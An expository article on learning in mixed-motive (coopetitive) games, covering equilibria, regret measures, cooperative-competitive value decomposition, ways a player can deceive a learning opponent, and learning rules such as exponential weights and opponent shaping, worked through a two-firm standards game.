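# Learning in coopetitive games and countering deceivers

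## What coopetitive games, learning and deception are

In a coopetitive game, the players can gain by working together, but they compete over who gets the gains. The word joins "cooperation" and "competition". Ray Noorda, who ran the software company Novell, was using it by the early 1990s, but it became popular through *Co-opetition*, a book on business strategy that Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff published in 1996. Nalebuff and Brandenburger (1997), in *Co‐opetition*, an article that followed the book, objected to describing business as war. One of their cases was The State, a newspaper in Columbia, South Carolina, which had lost market share to USA Today. The State needed some of its presses only for its large Sunday edition, so it began printing USA Today, which had no weekend edition, on weekdays. The two papers kept competing for readers. Such arrangements were fairly rare in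 1996, but Brandenburger and Nalebuff (2020), in *The Rules of Co-opetition*, call them common and name Apple and Samsung, DHL and UPS, and Ford and GM among the rivals that have tried them.

Game theorists had been studying these situations for decades under another name. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) remarked that English has "partners" for people with shared interests and "opponents" for people with conflicting ones, but no good word for people who are both. He settled on "mixed-motive game" for the situation they are in. A background paper on his shared 2005 economics prize (Nobel Prize, 2018) credits him with shifting attention from zero-sum games such as chess to the mix of common and conflicting interests in almost every decision that involves several people.

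Coopetitive games are the large class between games of pure common interest, where anything that raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, and games of pure conflict, where one player's gain is always another's loss, as in two-player zero-sum games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites a catalogue of the simplest games, those with two players and two actions each. If only the players' rankings of the outcomes matter, there are 144 such games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. The catalogue is weak evidence about how often each kind of game occurs in real life. But adding a third player also tends to create common interests, because two of the three can usually gain by cooperating, if only against the third.

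The two ends of the line, pure teamwork and pure conflict, are also easier to analyse than the middle. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a set of test environments for learning programs, point out that teamwork reduces to finding the best joint plan and pure conflict to guarding against the worst the opponent can do. Neither method works for games in between. Pant and Yu also report that management scholars disagree about using a single line, as some treat cooperation and competition as separate scales and a relationship can be high or low on each independently. The single line is good enough for games with known payoffs, and formal measures exist for how far along it a game lies.

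### The standards game

Two firms are each about to build a product on technical standard A or B. Customers will buy only if the two products work together. The first firm has a head start on A and the second on B, so each wants the industry to settle on its own favourite. Each cell below lists the first firm's payoff, then the second firm's.

| | Second firm chooses A | Second firm chooses B |
|---|---|---|
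| **First firm chooses A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First firm chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Each firm wants as much as it can get and does not care what the other gets. Some authors use the term coopetition differently. *Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost* (Mahesh, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) studies players who want to finish with the highest total of anyone. With that aim, the firms in the standards game have no reason to cooperate. The first firm is two points ahead if both choose A and two behind if both choose B, while a mismatch leaves them level. The second firm would therefore rather see both products fail than settle on A. The aim makes more sense in the three-player games that Mahesh and colleagues have in mind, where two players can pull ahead of the third together.

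A and B are the firms' *actions*. A *strategy* is a way of choosing among them. A player with a *pure strategy* always chooses the same action, while a player with a *mixed strategy* chooses at random with set probabilities, so payoffs become averages. A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others are doing. If the second firm chooses A, the first firm's best response is A, which earns it 3 instead of 0.

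A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. The standards game has three. Both firms choose A in one and B in another. In the third, the first firm chooses A with probability 3/4 and the second firm chooses A with probability 1/4. The first firm then expects 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 from A and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 from B, so it has no reason to prefer either, and the same is true of the second firm. The products match with probability only 3/8, and each firm expects less than the 1 that the less favoured firm gets in either of the other equilibria. Even if the firms know all three equilibria, they cannot tell from that alone which one to expect.

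Moving first changes that. Suppose the first firm is the *leader*, which commits to a strategy, and the second is the *follower*, which sees the commitment and responds. If the leader commits to A, the follower gets 1 by choosing A and nothing by choosing B, so it chooses A and the leader gets 3. A leader's *Stackelberg value* is the most it can earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy, pure or mixed. Mixing does not help in this game. If the leader chooses A with probability *p*, the follower earns on average *p* from A and 3(1 − *p*) from B, so it chooses A only when *p* is at least 3/4. The leader then earns 3*p*, which is largest when *p* is 1. If the second firm leads instead, it gets 3 and the first firm gets 1.

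The *maximin value* is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. If the first firm chooses A with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* when the second firm plays A and 1 − *p* when the second firm plays B. The smaller of these two numbers is largest when they are equal, at *p* = 1/4, which guarantees the firm an expected payoff of 0.75. The cautious firm chooses B, the standard it likes less, three times as often as A because a match on B is worth a third as much, and this gives it the same expected payoff whichever standard the second firm plays.

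Deception matters so much in coopetitive games because players can lose out by ignoring each other. When interests coincide completely, nobody gains by misleading a partner. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player that trusts nobody can still guarantee its maximin value, which equals its equilibrium payoff. In the standards game, a firm that ignores everything the other does can guarantee only 0.75, less than the 1 it would get by giving way. To do better, it has to pay attention to the other firm and adjust, which gives a deceiver a way to manipulate it.

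### Repeated play, learners and regret

A *repeated game* is the same game played over many rounds, with the payoffs added up or averaged. A *learner* is a player that uses what it has observed in earlier rounds to choose its actions by a rule. One simple rule, which computer scientists call "follow the leader", is to play whichever action would have earned the most so far. The "leader" is that action, not a player who commits first.

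The usual yardstick for a learner is *regret*: how much more it would have earned per round with its best single action, the others' actions held fixed. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a definition that comes to this over *n* rounds:

$$\text{Regret}=\max_{x}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(u_t(x)-u_t(a_t)\bigr)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action that the learner took in round *t*, and $u_t(x)$ is what action *x* would have paid in that round. *Swap regret* allows a finer kind of second thought. It is how much more the learner would have earned per round by replacing each action, wherever it played it, with the best substitute for that action. If *f* stands for a rule that assigns a substitute to every action (possibly the action itself), then

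$$\text{Swap regret}=\max_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(u_t(f(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\bigr)$$

In a four-round example of the standards game, the first firm is the learner. In round 1 each firm chooses the other's standard, so their choices don't match. Both switch in round 2 and again fail to match. In rounds 3 and 4 both choose B.

| Round | First firm | Second firm | First firm earns | A would have earned | B would have earned |
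|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | A | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | B | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The firm earned 2 and would have earned 3 by playing either action in every round, so its regret is (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. Swap regret considers each action separately. The firm played B in rounds 1, 3 and 4 and earned 2, where A would have earned 3. It played A in round 2 and earned nothing, where B would have earned 1. With both substitutions it would have earned 4, so its swap regret is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5.

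A learner has *vanishing* regret if this number shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, whatever sequence of payoffs it meets. Vanishing swap regret is a stronger guarantee. With only two actions the difference is slight, because there are only two possible substitutions and ordinary regret equals the larger of their gains. If ordinary regret vanishes, so does swap regret, which is the sum of those gains. With three or more actions, a learner can have no ordinary regret but still have high swap regret.

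Both measures take the other player's moves as given, which is a real limitation in a coopetitive game. If the first firm had played A in every round, the second firm might have switched to A as well, for a total of 12 over the four rounds, but the regret formula gives that choice a total of only 3.

### What counts as deception

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ordinary meaning of deception, which is causing someone to believe something untrue. Here, the deceiver must also gain by it. A learner that follows the leader picks the move that would be best if the other player's next move were drawn at random from that player's past moves. That assumption counts as the learner's belief, whether or not a learning program believes anything in a richer sense. A player who makes the assumption false, and gains by doing so, has deceived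 the learner.

Their example is the pool shark, who plays badly for small stakes or none. His opponent concludes that he is a poor player and agrees to play for money, and the shark then starts to play well. His early losses earn him money later only because the opponent drew that conclusion from them.

By contrast, a player who refuses to say how good he is keeps a secret. His opponent is ignorant but not mistaken, and an opponent who knows he is ignorant can stay out of the match or ask for odds. Hard bargaining need not be deceptive either. Suppose the second firm in the standards game declares that it will build on B whatever the first firm does, and means it. The first firm gets 1 instead of the 3 it hoped for, but everything it believes about the second firm is true. If the second firm would have switched to A had the first held out, the same declaration is a deception. An outside observer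 may see exactly the same moves in both cases.

There is more disagreement about whether randomising counts as deception. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so it makes sense to choose at random with equal chances. Earlier work often modelled deception as this kind of randomising, with the bluff in Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, as the standard example. Ahmadi and colleagues count it as mere unpredictability, and they define non-deceptive play as playing a fixed, publicly known mixed strategy. An opponent who knows the probabilities has a correct belief about everything knowable in advance, so its best response really is the best it can do. Even if the mixture is unannounced, a learner that follows the leader will come to play a best response to it over enough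 rounds, as long as the mixture never changes.

A poker player who bets on a worthless card hopes that his opponent will misjudge that card, so the older usage has some merit. But an opponent who knows how often he bluffs has the odds right, and if all randomising counted as deception, there would be no honest way to play matching pennies well. The narrower definition also supplies a baseline, the Stackelberg value, which is the most an honest player can earn. The deception bonus is whatever the best deceptive sequence of actions earns beyond that.

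### Four ways to mislead a learner

A deceiver can fake its preferences. Game theorists call a full description of a player's payoffs its *type*, which the player knows and the others have to guess. Suppose the first firm will lead in the standards game, but before committing it watches the second firm's choices to learn its type. The second firm chooses B every time, as a firm with no use for A would. The first firm concludes that the two can match only on B and commits to B. It gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if it had known the second firm's true type, while the deceiver gets 3 instead of 1.

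The pool shark builds up a false pattern of behaviour over time and then breaks it. He misleads his opponent about how his past play predicts his future play, and this can work even on an opponent who knows exactly what the shark wants. The trick needs a game in which the shark can gain by exploiting a habit the opponent has settled into. The standards game offers no such gain, because a firm that leads honestly already gets 3, the highest payoff in the table.

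A third method is to falsify the learner's own results. If someone can alter the figures that the first firm receives, so that a round that paid 3 appears as 0, the firm will turn away from A even though the second firm has been matching it all along. A related method changes the payoffs themselves. In the model of Mahesh and colleagues, one player pays to raise or lower what the others actually earn, for example by handing over some of its own winnings. This is a borderline case of deception because the others learn the truth about an altered game, but it still steers their behavior.

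The last kind of deception is the false promise. The two firms could agree to alternate between B and A, for an average of 2 each. The second firm proposes this, asks to start with B, collects its 3, and then stays on B in the next round. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that problems of trust and commitment like this one arise only where motives are mixed. Here the first firm had good reason to want the agreement, but the second had good reason to break it. If the second firm won't switch from B, the first firm can get 1 by also choosing B or nothing by choosing A.

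## Measuring how far interests agree and choosing an outcome to aim for

A designer building a learner for a coopetitive game needs to know where the players' interests agree and where they conflict, and has to decide which outcome would count as good. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) offers a method that helps with both in two-player games with payoffs in money.

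### Splitting a game into a shared half and an opposed half

For each outcome, take half the sum of the two payoffs and half the difference between them. Half the sum is what each player would get if they pooled their earnings and divided them equally. Half the difference is how far the first player is above that average, or below it if the number is negative. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two payoffs, then

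$$u_1=\frac{u_1+u_2}{2}+\frac{u_1-u_2}{2},\qquad u_2=\frac{u_1+u_2}{2}-\frac{u_1-u_2}{2}$$

Taken over all the outcomes, the averages make up a game of pure common interest, and the half-differences make up a zero-sum game. Kalai and Kalai call this the cooperative-competitive, or "coco", decomposition. In the standards game it looks like this:

| Outcome | Shared half (each firm) | Opposed half (first firm, second firm) |
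|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 2 | 1, −1 |
| Both choose B | 2 | −1, 1 |
| They differ | 0 | 0, 0 |

The firms agree that a match beats a mismatch, by an average of 2 each. They disagree about which standard to match on, because each firm gets 1 more than the average on the standard it prefers and 1 less on the other. The game would be pure conflict if every number in the shared half were the same, and pure common interest if each firm's numbers in the opposed half were the same for every outcome.

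The *coco value* adds the best outcome of the shared half to the minimax value of the opposed half, which is what a player gets from that zero-sum game when both play it well:

$$\text{coco}_1=\max_{a}\frac{u_1(a)+u_2(a)}{2}+\text{minimax}\left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{2}\right)$$

The second player gets the first term minus the second. In the opposed half of the standards game, the first firm can guarantee itself at least 0 by choosing A, and the second can do the same by choosing B, so this half is worth 0 to both. The best shared outcome is worth 2, so the coco value is (2, 2). The firms can reach it if both choose A and the first pays the second 1, or if both choose B and the second pays the first 1.

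The opposed half represents what the players could threaten to do if talks failed, though nobody plays it. Each player's coco value works out to what it would earn if both carried out their threats, plus half of whatever cooperation adds. In the standards game, each firm threatens to stick to its own standard, which would earn them nothing, and cooperation adds 4.

The players in Kalai and Kalai's own example are less evenly matched. Two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. If both choose the same place, they split the demand. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. Without cooperating, both go to the beach and earn $50 and $100. They would earn more in total if the first seller went to the airport, but that seller would then get only $40 while the other got $200. The coco value is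 $95 and $145, so the second seller pays the first $55 to go to the airport, and each ends up $45 better off than if both had gone to the beach.

Private information also counts as a strength. In another version of the example, beach demand is 200 on a sunny day and zero on a cloudy one. The two are equally likely, and only the first seller knows which it will be. Average demand is still 100, but the coco value rises to $115 for the first seller and $145 for the second. Knowing the weather adds $20 to what the two can earn together, and all of it goes to the first seller.

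Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only way of valuing these games that meets six conditions. One condition is that the players together earn as much as they can. Another, which is easy to dispute, is that a player never benefits from losing one of its actions. If the first firm makes itself unable to build on B, it gets 3, like a leader that commits to A. The coco value still gives it only 2, because the second firm could threaten to choose B anyway. A firm that can move first may therefore turn down a coco deal, which Kalai and Kalai's procedures allow because joining is voluntary. Once both players have joined, the agreement binds them.

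The method also needs payoffs in a currency that both players value equally and can transfer to each other. Doubling all the second firm's payoffs changes neither its preferences nor any of the three equilibria, but it moves the coco value to (3.5, 3.5). *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) points out that where payments are possible, the value is easy to compute even for large games, because both halves can be solved quickly. For games with more players, Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* defines a value that matches Kalai and Kalai's when there are only two.

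### Exaggerating an outside option

Because the coco value depends on what each player could do without a deal, a deceiver can gain by lying about it. Suppose the second firm claims that it would get 2 by choosing B while the first firm chooses A, perhaps because loyal customers would buy its product even if it worked with nothing else. If the first firm believes this, it thinks that outcome would leave it 1 below the two firms' average instead of level with it. Choosing A then no longer protects it in the opposed half, where the most it can guarantee itself is −1. The coco value moves from (2, 2) to (1, 3). The firms could reach this by both choosing B with no payment, or by both choosing A with the first firm paying 2 instead of 1. Either way, the lie shifts 1 from the first firm to the second.

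A bigger lie helps the second firm only up to a claim of 2. A claim of 1 moves the value half as far, to (1.5, 2.5), but any claim between 2 and 4 has the same effect as a claim of 2, because the first firm can always give way and choose B itself, which leaves it no more than 1 below the average. A claim above 4 hurts the second firm. The mismatch then looks like the best joint outcome, so the deal would have the second firm choose B alone and pay the first out of earnings that don't exist.

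A moderate lie works because the firms match, so nobody finds out what B alone would have earned. Kalai and Kalai have a procedure for players with private information that reduces this problem, provided that everyone can work out afterwards what every pair of actions would have paid. Each player first puts the action it would take without a deal into a sealed envelope. If both agree to take part, they open the envelopes, choose their real actions together and wait until the payoffs are known. Side payments then give each player half the total they actually earned, plus or minus half the gap between their payoffs under the envelope actions. If B alone would have earned nothing and the first firm's envelope holds A, the second firm ends up with 2, whatever it claimed beforehand. But a first firm that believed the lie might put B in its envelope, since its best reply to a rival set on B is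 to choose B too. The envelopes would then match on B, which puts the second firm 1 above the average, so it would end up with 3.

The hot-dog sellers can meet this requirement because everyone eventually sees the weather. Kalai and Kalai admit that the requirement is demanding, and give the example of a person's satisfaction from owning a work of art, which nobody else can check. The standards game probably falls between these two cases. Market research might show whether customers would have bought an incompatible product, but the second firm is likely to have the best data on its own customers.

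### Deciding some things jointly and others alone

Kalai and Kalai let the players negotiate over everything, whereas the mathematician David Carfì's model separates what the players decide together from what each decides alone. *A model of coopetitive games and the Greek crisis* (Carfì and Schilirò, 2011) applies this model to trade between Germany and Greece. Germany chooses how much to consume, Greece chooses how much to invest, and the two jointly choose how many Greek exports Germany will import. Each possible level of imports produces an ordinary game, in which each country does what is best for itself. The countries look at the equilibria of all these games and agree on a level of imports. Carfì's "properly coopetitive" solution is a compromise among the best of those equilibria that moves each country the same fraction of the way from its worst payoff among them to its best.

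In this example the compromise fails because it leaves Germany worse off than having no imports. All three quantities run from 0 to 1, and each country does best to consume or invest the full amount, whatever the level of imports *z*. With one simple choice of the model's constants, Germany then gets 1.5 − *z* and Greece gets 1 + 2*z*. The compromise is *z* = 0.5, which gives Germany 1 and Greece 2. Carfì and Schilirò concede that this solution is unrealistic. They instead recommend full imports, which produce the highest total, 3.5, and a contract to share it. With the same constants, their sharing rule gives Germany about 1.83 and Greece about 1.67, so both do better than the 1.5 and 1 they would get without imports. This requires Greece to pay Germany about 1.33.

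Carfì and Schilirò assumed these payoff functions rather than estimating them from data. The gain exists only because, in their formulas, a unit of imports helps Greece more than it hurts Germany. The model requires a binding agreement on imports and, if both countries are to benefit, an enforceable payment. Neither country has to promise anything about its own consumption or investment.

Joint decisions can sometimes replace payments. In the standards game, the firms could jointly choose the odds of a lottery between A and B, then both build on whichever standard is drawn. Carfì's compromise is a fair coin toss, which gives each firm 2 on average without any payment between them. A firm that expects its rival to follow the result does best to follow it too, although the loser might still build on its own preferred standard in the hope that the winner will switch.

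### Giving weight to a partner's payoff

Pant and Yu (2025), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, leave the actions alone and change what the players are trying to maximise. Player *i* counts its own payoff, $\pi_i$, and adds a fraction of each partner's:

$$U_i=\pi_i+\sum_{j\neq i}D_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

The *interdependence matrix* is the table of weights $D_{ij}$, each between 0 and 1. To find a weight, an analyst lists player *i*'s goals, rates how important each one is, and judges how badly *i* needs *j* to achieve it. The need is 1 if *j* is the only possible provider, and lower if there are alternatives. $D_{ij}$ is the average need, weighted by importance. In Pant and Yu's example, an app developer cares about access to a platform (importance 0.6, need 1) and about being discovered by users (importance 0.4, need 0.6). Its weight on the platform is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6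 = 0.84. The platform can easily find other developers, so its weight on this one is only 0.1. Pant and Yu define a coopetitive equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game with the new payoffs.

If each firm in the standards game put a weight of 0.5 on the other's payoff, matching on A would be worth 3.5 to the first firm and 2.5 to the second, and these values would be reversed for matching on B. The firms' interests would conflict less, but both matches would still be equilibria, and the payoffs would not determine which one to choose.

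This approach can count the same benefit twice. Pant and Yu present the weights as self-interest, not kindness, because the developer needs the platform to reach its own goals. But if the developer's payoff includes its sales on the platform, that payoff already reflects much of what the platform does for the developer. The weights make more sense when the payoffs leave something out, such as the developer's need for the platform to survive into next year.

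Pant and Yu assume that a contract divides the joint gains in advance, in proportion to bargaining power, but that each player still chooses how much to invest. In the example, they score the platform's power at 5 and the developer's at 1, so the platform gets 83% of the joint gains. Bargaining power depends partly on outside options, so a player can gain by exaggerating them here as well. If the developer raised its score to 2 by making up a rival platform that wanted its app, its share would grow from 17% to 29%. A later report under the same title, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), adds reciprocity, which lets players sustain cooperation by making their behaviour depend on each other's.

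The evidence for the 2025 model is fairly weak. Pant and Yu compared it with a joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels. With a logarithmic formula for how investment creates value, the model produced a 41% rise in cooperation, inside the 15–50% range they give for the real venture. With a power function, it produced 166%. They recommend the logarithmic version, with its constant set at 20, because it fits this case, so the good fit is little evidence of how the model would do elsewhere. One of their simulations also seems to conflict with their formulas. They set the joint gains to zero, raised the weight each player puts on the other's payoff from 0 to 0.9, and report that investment rose by more than half. But without joint gains, their payoff formula gives one player's investment no effect on the other's payoff, so extra weight on that payoff should not change investment.

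### What counts as success

When no one can enforce a deal, a Nash equilibrium is a natural target because no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. It can still be a poor outcome. *Asymmetric R&D Alliances and Coopetitive Games* (Baglieri, Carfì and Dagnino, 2012) describes a firm deciding whether to enter a market while the incumbent chooses between high and low prices. Entry with high prices pays the entrant 4 and the incumbent 2, and entry with low prices pays them 0 and 3. If the entrant stays out, it gets nothing, and the incumbent gets 3 with high prices or 4 with low ones. The incumbent earns more with low prices in either case, so the entrant earns nothing in equilibrium.

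A designer who wants the highest total payoff would choose entry with high prices, but the incumbent would refuse, since it can get at least 3 by cutting prices. A payment from the entrant can solve this. The coco value is (1.5, 4.5), so the entrant keeps 1.5 of its 4 and pays the incumbent the other 2.5.

In the standards game, the choice of target decides which of these four patterns of play count as successes:

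| Play over many rounds | Average payoffs | Equilibrium in every round? | Total | First firm's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose A | 3, 1 | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| Both alternate between A and B together | 2, 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Both always choose B | 1, 3 | Yes | 4 | −2 |
| First always chooses A, second always B | 0, 0 | No | 0 | 0 |

A designer who looks only for equilibrium, or only at the total, would accept any of the first three outcomes, even if the second firm had reached B by lying. One who looks only for equal payoffs would accept the stalemate in the last row. A fair split is a sensible target only if the total is also high. Two firms that mainly want to beat each other are actually playing the opposed half of the game, and they end up in the stalemate.

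The target also determines which lies benefit the liar. If the first firm's learner aims for the highest total and no money changes hands, the second firm can break the tie between the two standards in its favour without inventing an outside option. It only has to claim that a match on B is worth slightly more than 3 to it.

In their test environments, Pant and Yu let learning programs play the same game for three different rewards: the player's own payoff, that payoff plus weighted shares of the partners' payoffs, or the average payoff of all players. If one program does better than another under one reward but worse under a different one, its advantage depends on the reward as well as the game.

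A firm that wants to make money rather than beat its rival would score its learner on the learner's own average payoff, and could use the coco value as a benchmark for a fair deal. In the standards game, an average below 2 would be a reason to investigate but not proof of deception, because a rival that had honestly committed to B first would limit the learner to a payoff of 1.

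## Choosing a learning rule for games with mixed interests

After choosing a target, a designer needs a rule for how the learner will pursue it. Some rules assume that the learner doesn't influence the other players' behaviour, and look for the best reply to it. Others take into account that the other players are also learning, so the learner's current move affects what they do later. The first kind has much firmer guarantees, but prevents cooperation in some coopetitive games.

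### Rules that minimise regret

Follow the leader, which plays the action with the best record so far, can fail completely in the standards game. If the second firm can predict the first firm's choice, it can choose the other standard every time and leave the first firm with nothing. Hartline proves that every rule without randomness has this weakness, because an opponent who knows the rule can work out the next move. A learner must therefore randomise for its regret to vanish against every opponent.

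The standard way to do this is *exponential weights*. The learner keeps a running total $U_x$ of what each action *x* would have earned so far, and chooses *x* with probability

$$P(x)=\frac{(1+\epsilon)^{U_x/h}}{\sum_{y}(1+\epsilon)^{U_y/h}}$$

Here *h* is the highest possible payoff and ε is the learning rate. Suppose the first firm uses this rule with ε = 1, and the second firm chooses A once and then B three times. The first firm starts with a probability of 1/2 for A. After the first round, A has a total of 3 and B has 0, so the probability rises to 2/3. It then falls to 0.61, 0.56 and 1/2 as B's total also reaches 3. A higher learning rate helps the firm find a good action faster but also makes it easier to mislead.

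If the designer sets ε to suit the number of rounds *n* and the number of actions *k*, expected regret is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ per round. For the standards game, this is about 0.16 over 1,000 rounds and 0.05 over 10,000. The guarantee is weaker if the firm sees only the payoff from the action it chose. It must then try both actions occasionally and divide each payoff by the probability of choosing that action. If the firm chooses A with probability 1/4 and earns 3, it records 12 for A and 0 for B, and these estimates are correct on average. The best bound Hartline quotes for this case is about 0.09 over 10,000 rounds.

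Learning rules with vanishing regret are attractive mainly because they need no theory about the opponent. The best single action always earns at least the maximin value, so a learner using such a rule ends up with at least that much too. In the standards game the maximin value is 0.75, but the learner can earn much more if its rival is accommodating.

Suppose both firms use rules of this kind, and we record how often each pair of choices occurs. These frequencies form a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if neither firm would have earned more by always choosing the same standard, given how often the other firm chose each one. This means that neither firm has any regret, so as both firms' regret vanishes, the frequencies must approach such an equilibrium.

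The theorem rules out only a record in which some firm earns less than it could have by playing a single action throughout, such as the stalemate in which each firm holds to its own standard. The firms could still match on A in every round, or on B. They could also switch between A and B together and average 2 each, since the first firm would have earned only 1.5 by sticking to A. In the standards game, each firm's average can be anything from 0.75 to 3.

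The theorem also doesn't guarantee that play settles down. Two exponential-weights learners playing matching pennies can cycle. When the player who wants a mismatch leans towards heads, the player who wants a match follows, the first player moves to tails, and the cycle continues. Each shows heads about half the time over many rounds, but both may be far from even odds in a given round. Hartline adds that, on standard assumptions, no algorithm can quickly find a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, so no simple learning rule can reliably reach one quickly.

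### Why these rules defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists the learner's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Learner defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays more in either column, by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other defects. So each round in which the learner cooperates adds at least 1 to the lead that "always defect" has over it. If $n_{CC}$ is the number of rounds in which both cooperate and $n_{CD}$ the number in which only the learner does, then

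$$\text{Regret}\;\geq\;\frac{2n_{CC}+n_{CD}}{n}\;\geq\;\frac{n_{CC}+n_{CD}}{n}$$

The last fraction is the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates, so this share cannot exceed the learner's average regret. With exponential weights, the learner cooperates on average in at most about 8% of 10,000 rounds, and in less than 1% of a million rounds. These limits hold whatever the other player does, even if that player is keen to cooperate.

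Tit-for-tat, the classic strategy of that sort, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006) point out that a no-regret learner must defect against tit-for-tat, which earns 1 per round when constant cooperation would earn 3. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use payoffs a fifth as large and report that two regret minimisers end up with 0.2 each, while two tit-for-tat players end up with 0.6 each.

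Yet the tit-for-tat players are the ones who do badly by the usual measure, regret. They cooperate in every round, and each has a regret of 2 per round because defecting would have scored 5 instead of 3 if the other had kept cooperating. Regret holds the other player's actions fixed. That assumption is badly wrong in this game, because the other player would have stopped cooperating after one round. Powers and colleagues trace the assumption to the theory's origins in large populations, where one player's behaviour has little effect on what the others do later.

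The standards game poses less of a problem, because each firm's best action depends on what the other does. A designer should therefore check early whether one action is best against everything the other players can do. If so, a regret minimiser will eventually play it almost all the time, even if the result is poor.

### Counting how the other player would have reacted

The obvious repair is to change the yardstick. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define *policy regret*, which compares the learner with what one action would have earned if the learner had played it from the start and the opponent had reacted to that:

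$$\text{Policy regret}=\max_{x}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(u_t(x,\dots,x)-u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\bigr)$$

The payoff $u_t$ now depends on everything the learner has done. Against tit-for-tat, a learner that always cooperates earns 3 per round, while one that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. The defector's policy regret is therefore close to 2 per round, and the cooperator's is zero.

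If the opponent reacts only to the last few rounds, an ordinary learning rule can achieve vanishing policy regret by making its choices in blocks. Suppose the learner holds each action for ten rounds and treats the block's average payoff as the result of one choice. Against tit-for-tat, a block of cooperation earns between 2.7 and 3 per round, depending on how the previous block ended, and a block of defection earns between 1 and 1.4, so the learner can now detect that cooperation earns more. Learning is slower, because 10,000 rounds yield only 1,000 choices and testing an action takes a whole block.

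No learning rule can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. One such opponent might cooperate for ever if the learner's first move is to cooperate, and defect for ever otherwise, while another does the reverse. No later move changes how either opponent plays, so whatever odds the learner uses for its first move, its policy regret stays high against at least one of them.

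Ordinary regret and policy regret can also conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some settings any play that does well on one must do badly on the other. Against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a learner has to defect almost always to have no ordinary regret, and cooperate almost always to have no policy regret. The paper also proves that both kinds of regret vanish when two self-interested players both use slowly adjusting rules such as exponential weights. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma those two players still defect and get 1 each. Their policy regret vanishes because the theorem defines it by the effect of changing the last few rounds of play, and a slow learner barely reacts to a few rounds.

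Liu and colleagues therefore compare the learner with strategies that can respond to the history of play. By this measure, a pair of tit-for-tat players has vanishing regret, but so does a pair that always defects, since neither player can do better than defect against an opponent who always defects. The measure no longer penalises cooperation, but minimising it does not guarantee cooperation. It is also hard to minimise. Of the paper's three algorithms, one relies on a solver for difficult optimisation problems, another minimises a simplified version of the measure, and the third requires opponents to change their strategies slowly.

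### Shaping the other learner

A player facing a learner can influence what it learns, as well as allow for its reactions. Powers and colleagues describe a game in which one of a player's two actions, Down, is better than the other, Up, whatever the opponent does. If the player keeps playing Down, the opponent learns a reply that gives the player 2. If the player keeps playing Up, the opponent learns a different reply, and the player gets 3. Powers and colleagues conclude that learning and teaching are inseparable in repeated games.

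*Opponent shaping* builds the teaching into the learning rule. It began with *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, whose method goes by the acronym LOLA. An ordinary learner asks which small change to its strategy would raise its payoff against the opponent's current strategy. A LOLA learner first predicts the small change that the opponent is about to make, and then looks for the change of its own that would earn the most afterwards. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the numbers that define the two strategies, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the players' expected payoffs and η is the opponent's learning rate, the LOLA learner increases

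$$V_1\bigl(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\bigr)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$ is the direction in which the opponent's payoff rises fastest. It depends on $\theta_1$, so the learner can steer the opponent's next step by changing its own strategy.

In the standards game, the difference can decide which standard wins. Suppose the first firm chooses A with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, starting at *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.2. After each round, each firm moves its probability by a tenth of the slope of its payoff. If both are ordinary learners, the first firm lowers *p* because its rival mostly plays B. The second firm lowers *q*, and they end up on B.

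The slope of the second firm's payoff is 4*p* − 3, so raising *p* pushes the second firm towards A. If the first firm now uses LOLA, it takes this effect into account, and its own slope changes from −0.2 to +0.44. It therefore raises *p*. The second firm starts turning towards A once *p* passes 3/4, and about a dozen adjustments later both firms are on A. The first firm has in effect become the leader without announcing anything, and it earns 3 instead of 1.

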